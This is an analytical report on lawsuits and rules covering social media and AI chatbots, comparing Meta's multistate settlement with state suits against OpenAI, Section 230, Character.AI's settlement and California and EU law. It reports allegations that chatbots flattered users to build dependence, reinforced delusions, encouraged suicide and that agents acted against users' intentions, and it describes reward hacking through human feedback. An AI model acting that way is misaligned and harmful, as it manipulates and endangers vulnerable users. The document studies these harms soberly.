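The Wisconsin Department of Justice (2026) puts Meta's settlement payment at up to $17.1 billion, while Meta puts it at about $18 billion. The difference is probably a separate agreement with Texas, which AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) includes in its total of about $18 billion. Meta will pay roughly 30% of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar limits and make matching payments. Meta argues that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. If so, they could also move to a companion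 app, which the condition does not cover.

In *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026), the Center for Digital Democracy welcomes the settlement's changes but objects that they leave Meta's advertising business alone. It calculates that each year's payment equals about ten days of Meta's profit, and notes that much of the agreement relies on Meta to identify which users are children.

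Some of these terms would transfer to a chatbot more easily than others:

| Term for Meta | Nearest equivalent in a chatbot | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit and night block | The same | Could cut off someone in distress |
| Muted notifications | No unprompted messages | Few |
| Feed without personalisation | Conversation without memory | The model can still flatter the user |
| No autoplay | No questions or teasers that invite another reply | Some follow-up questions are useful |
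| Hidden likes | None | |

Meta's time limits exempt direct messages so that teenagers can keep in touch with friends and family. A companion app consists almost entirely of messages, so a regulator copying these rules would have to decide whether to exempt conversations with a chatbot like messages to a friend or limit them like time on a feed. None of the terms would stop a chatbot from endorsing a delusion in the first ten minutes of a conversation.

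### The claims against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its 83-page complaint alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). Florida also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable.

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. These states filed separately, but they share lawyers and their complaints share long passages of text (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Their main charge is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not. New Mexico had won against Meta with a similar charge under its consumer protection law.

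The states' more specific allegations overlap only partly with the cases against Meta:

| Allegation against OpenAI | Counterpart in the cases against Meta |
|---|---|
| It used flattery and imitation of human emotion to increase engagement and build dependence | Features that drive compulsive use |
| It collected children's data without proper consent | Much the same |
| ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice | None |
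| ChatGPT reinforced paranoia and delusions | None |
| ChatGPT encouraged or assisted violence and suicide | At most a partial one, since feeds mainly show what other people have posted |
| AI agents committed computer crimes or acted against the user's intention | None |

The states still have to prove all of these allegations. The first allegation depends partly on what OpenAI intended. The GPT-4o episode suggests that training on approval can make a model flatter people without anyone intending it. That would weaken a claim of deliberate manipulation, but not a claim that OpenAI knew about the problem and continued to call the product safe.

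The claims about agents have the least to do with social media and are the closest to what Rohin Shah considered the core of AI alignment. The states cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some of the states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. Meta's settlement includes no similar restriction.

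People who say ChatGPT harmed them or their relatives have filed dozens of private suits. In one of the best known, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued in August 2025. OpenAI replied that he had misused the product and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that had already helped bring a dozen cases, filed four more on the day the eight states sued. A mother had filed a proposed class action over children's data the day before.

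OpenAI responded to the states by pointing to its parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate models. It said no system can be perfect and rules should apply to the whole industry, according to Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger safeguards. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews products for children, rated it an "unacceptable risk" in October. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026) quotes Common Sense Media's finding that ChatGPT did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. This failure concerns what the chatbot says, whereas break reminders are a remedy taken from social media.

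### Section 230 and a chatbot's own words

Section 230, enacted in 1996, prevented Kaley's lawyers from relying on harmful posts, so they had to argue that the design of the apps was defective regardless of what the posts contained.

Section 230 protects companies only for information that somebody else provided, and it defines a provider as anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. A company whose model composes a sentence appears to meet that definition. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated content that went beyond selecting or digesting what others had written.

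A company could argue that the user supplied the prompt and that the model learned from other people's text. This argument is strongest when a chatbot quotes a web page, much as a search engine does. It is weak when the chatbot tells a user that their family is plotting against them, because nobody else wrote that sentence.

Stan reports that courts have rejected Section 230 defences for chatbots, but the best-known early ruling came in a case where the company did not rely on that defence. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters, died by suicide. The company asked the court to dismiss the case mainly on free speech grounds. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She let Garcia's product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather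 than the ideas its characters expressed.

Chatbot companies may therefore be easier to sue than social media companies, because plaintiffs can complain about what the chatbot said. But a court order restricting what a company's model may say would still raise free speech questions, perhaps harder ones than those that deterred Biedscheid from ordering changes to Meta's algorithms.

### Settlement and bankruptcy at Character.AI

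In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed the company's technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They did not disclose the terms. Because the cases settled before trial, other courts have no verdict on whether the chatbot caused the deaths.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October. It had more than $50 million in debt and blamed high development costs, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The company also cited legal troubles, according to the headline of CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Disney has offered $20 million to license the technology.

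The threat of damages has limits in both industries. Meta earned about $60 billion in profit in 2025 and can absorb very large penalties. A small company that makes companion chatbots may be unable to pay even modest ones, and another owner can keep its technology in use. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore wants Congress to require chatbot companies to test their products for foreseeable harm to children before releasing them. No federal law now specifically requires such testing.

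### Rules for engagement and rules for companions

Legislators have begun to write separate rules for chatbots. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. People harmed by violations can sue for at least $1,000 for each one.

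An earlier draft would have required operators to prevent rewards at unpredictable intervals, such as those slot machines give. Legislators removed this provision, so the final law mostly addresses disclosure and crises rather than engagement. Its break reminder is much less frequent than Meta's prompt every 15 minutes, and a teenager who talks to a companion for an hour each evening may never see one. Disclosure probably does little to prevent attachment either, as the history of ELIZA suggests.

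European rules divide the problem differently:

| Rule | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Companion chatbots | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Harmful manipulation by any AI system | In effect since 2 February 2025 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Risks from large platforms and search engines, including addictive design | Preliminary finding against TikTok in February 2026 |
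| EU Digital Fairness Act | Expected to cover addictive design in consumer products | Planned; the European Commission scheduled a proposal for late 2026 |

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems from using manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban applies whether the distortion is the system's objective or only its effect. The Commission's guidelines extend it to a system that learns manipulative techniques by gaming human feedback, which is close to what Kirk and colleagues call social reward hacking.

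The requirement of significant harm narrows the ban considerably. A chatbot that encourages a user's psychosis could plausibly meet it, but one that makes people slightly too confident they were right in a quarrel probably would not, even if it did this to millions.

The Digital Services Act has a lower threshold because it requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks before anyone proves an individual injury. But its main categories are search engines and services that host other people's content, so it is hard to apply to a chatbot's own replies, much as Section 230 is. The finding against TikTok is also only preliminary, so the company can reply or offer changes before the Commission makes a final decision.

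### What one case can establish

A detailed case report can show that a harm is possible and sometimes how it happened. In 2025, doctors at the University of Washington described a man who had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He developed paranoia and hallucinations, and recovered with treatment. Bromide poisoning is well understood, so the doctors could be confident about the physical cause. But they never saw the conversation, so they could not check what ChatGPT had told him.

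In lawsuits over delusions or suicide, the family may have every message the person exchanged with the chatbot, which is far better evidence of influence than a record of time spent on a feed. But these harms have many causes, and the transcript cannot show what would have happened if the person had never used the chatbot. The 19 logs of people who reported psychological harm cannot show this either.

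Cases also provide little evidence of how often harm occurs. Worldwide, about 9 in 100,000 people die by suicide each year. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, so at that rate more than 100,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even if the product had no effect. Many would have mentioned their distress to it. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users, about 1.2 million people at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That figure measures how many people in danger talk to ChatGPT, not whether it helps or harms them.

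Even good evidence about frequency would not settle individual cases. If a product raises the risk of some injury, the share of injuries among its users that it caused is:

share caused by the product = (risk with the product − risk without it) ÷ risk with the product

Suppose a chatbot raises the yearly risk of a serious breakdown from 10 in 100,000 users to 15. Among 100 million users, it would cause 5,000 extra breakdowns a year, a third of the total. On these figures alone, though, any given user's breakdown would probably have happened anyway. Statistics alone can show that the product probably caused an individual plaintiff's breakdown only if it more than doubles the risk. A transcript can make the link more or less likely in a particular case, but a jury that saw only the worst transcripts could not tell how many breakdowns the product had caused.
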